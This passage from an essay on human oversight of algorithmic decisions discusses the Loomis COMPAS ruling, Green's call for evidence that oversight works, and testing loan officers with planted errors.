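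In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores on the understanding that they would be told of the tool's limitations and use their own discretion. The court did not require anyone to test whether judges who receive such a warning give the scores the right weight.

Green would require an agency, before adopting a system, to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight would work. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This is slower than appointing a reviewer and could delay systems that make fewer mistakes than the officials they would replace. An even-handed rule would require the same evidence about the officials.

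The experiments support Green's demand for evidence more than general pessimism about reviewers, because the results vary so much with the task and the arrangement. The AI Act will require institutions to choose competent overseers with real authority, but an overseer can have both and still miss mistakes. Ana's bank could test its officers by adding invented applications with known errors, such as a repaid loan listed as unpaid, to their ordinary work. The test would show how many of the errors they caught and how many sound decisions they overturned. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens to see whether they notice.
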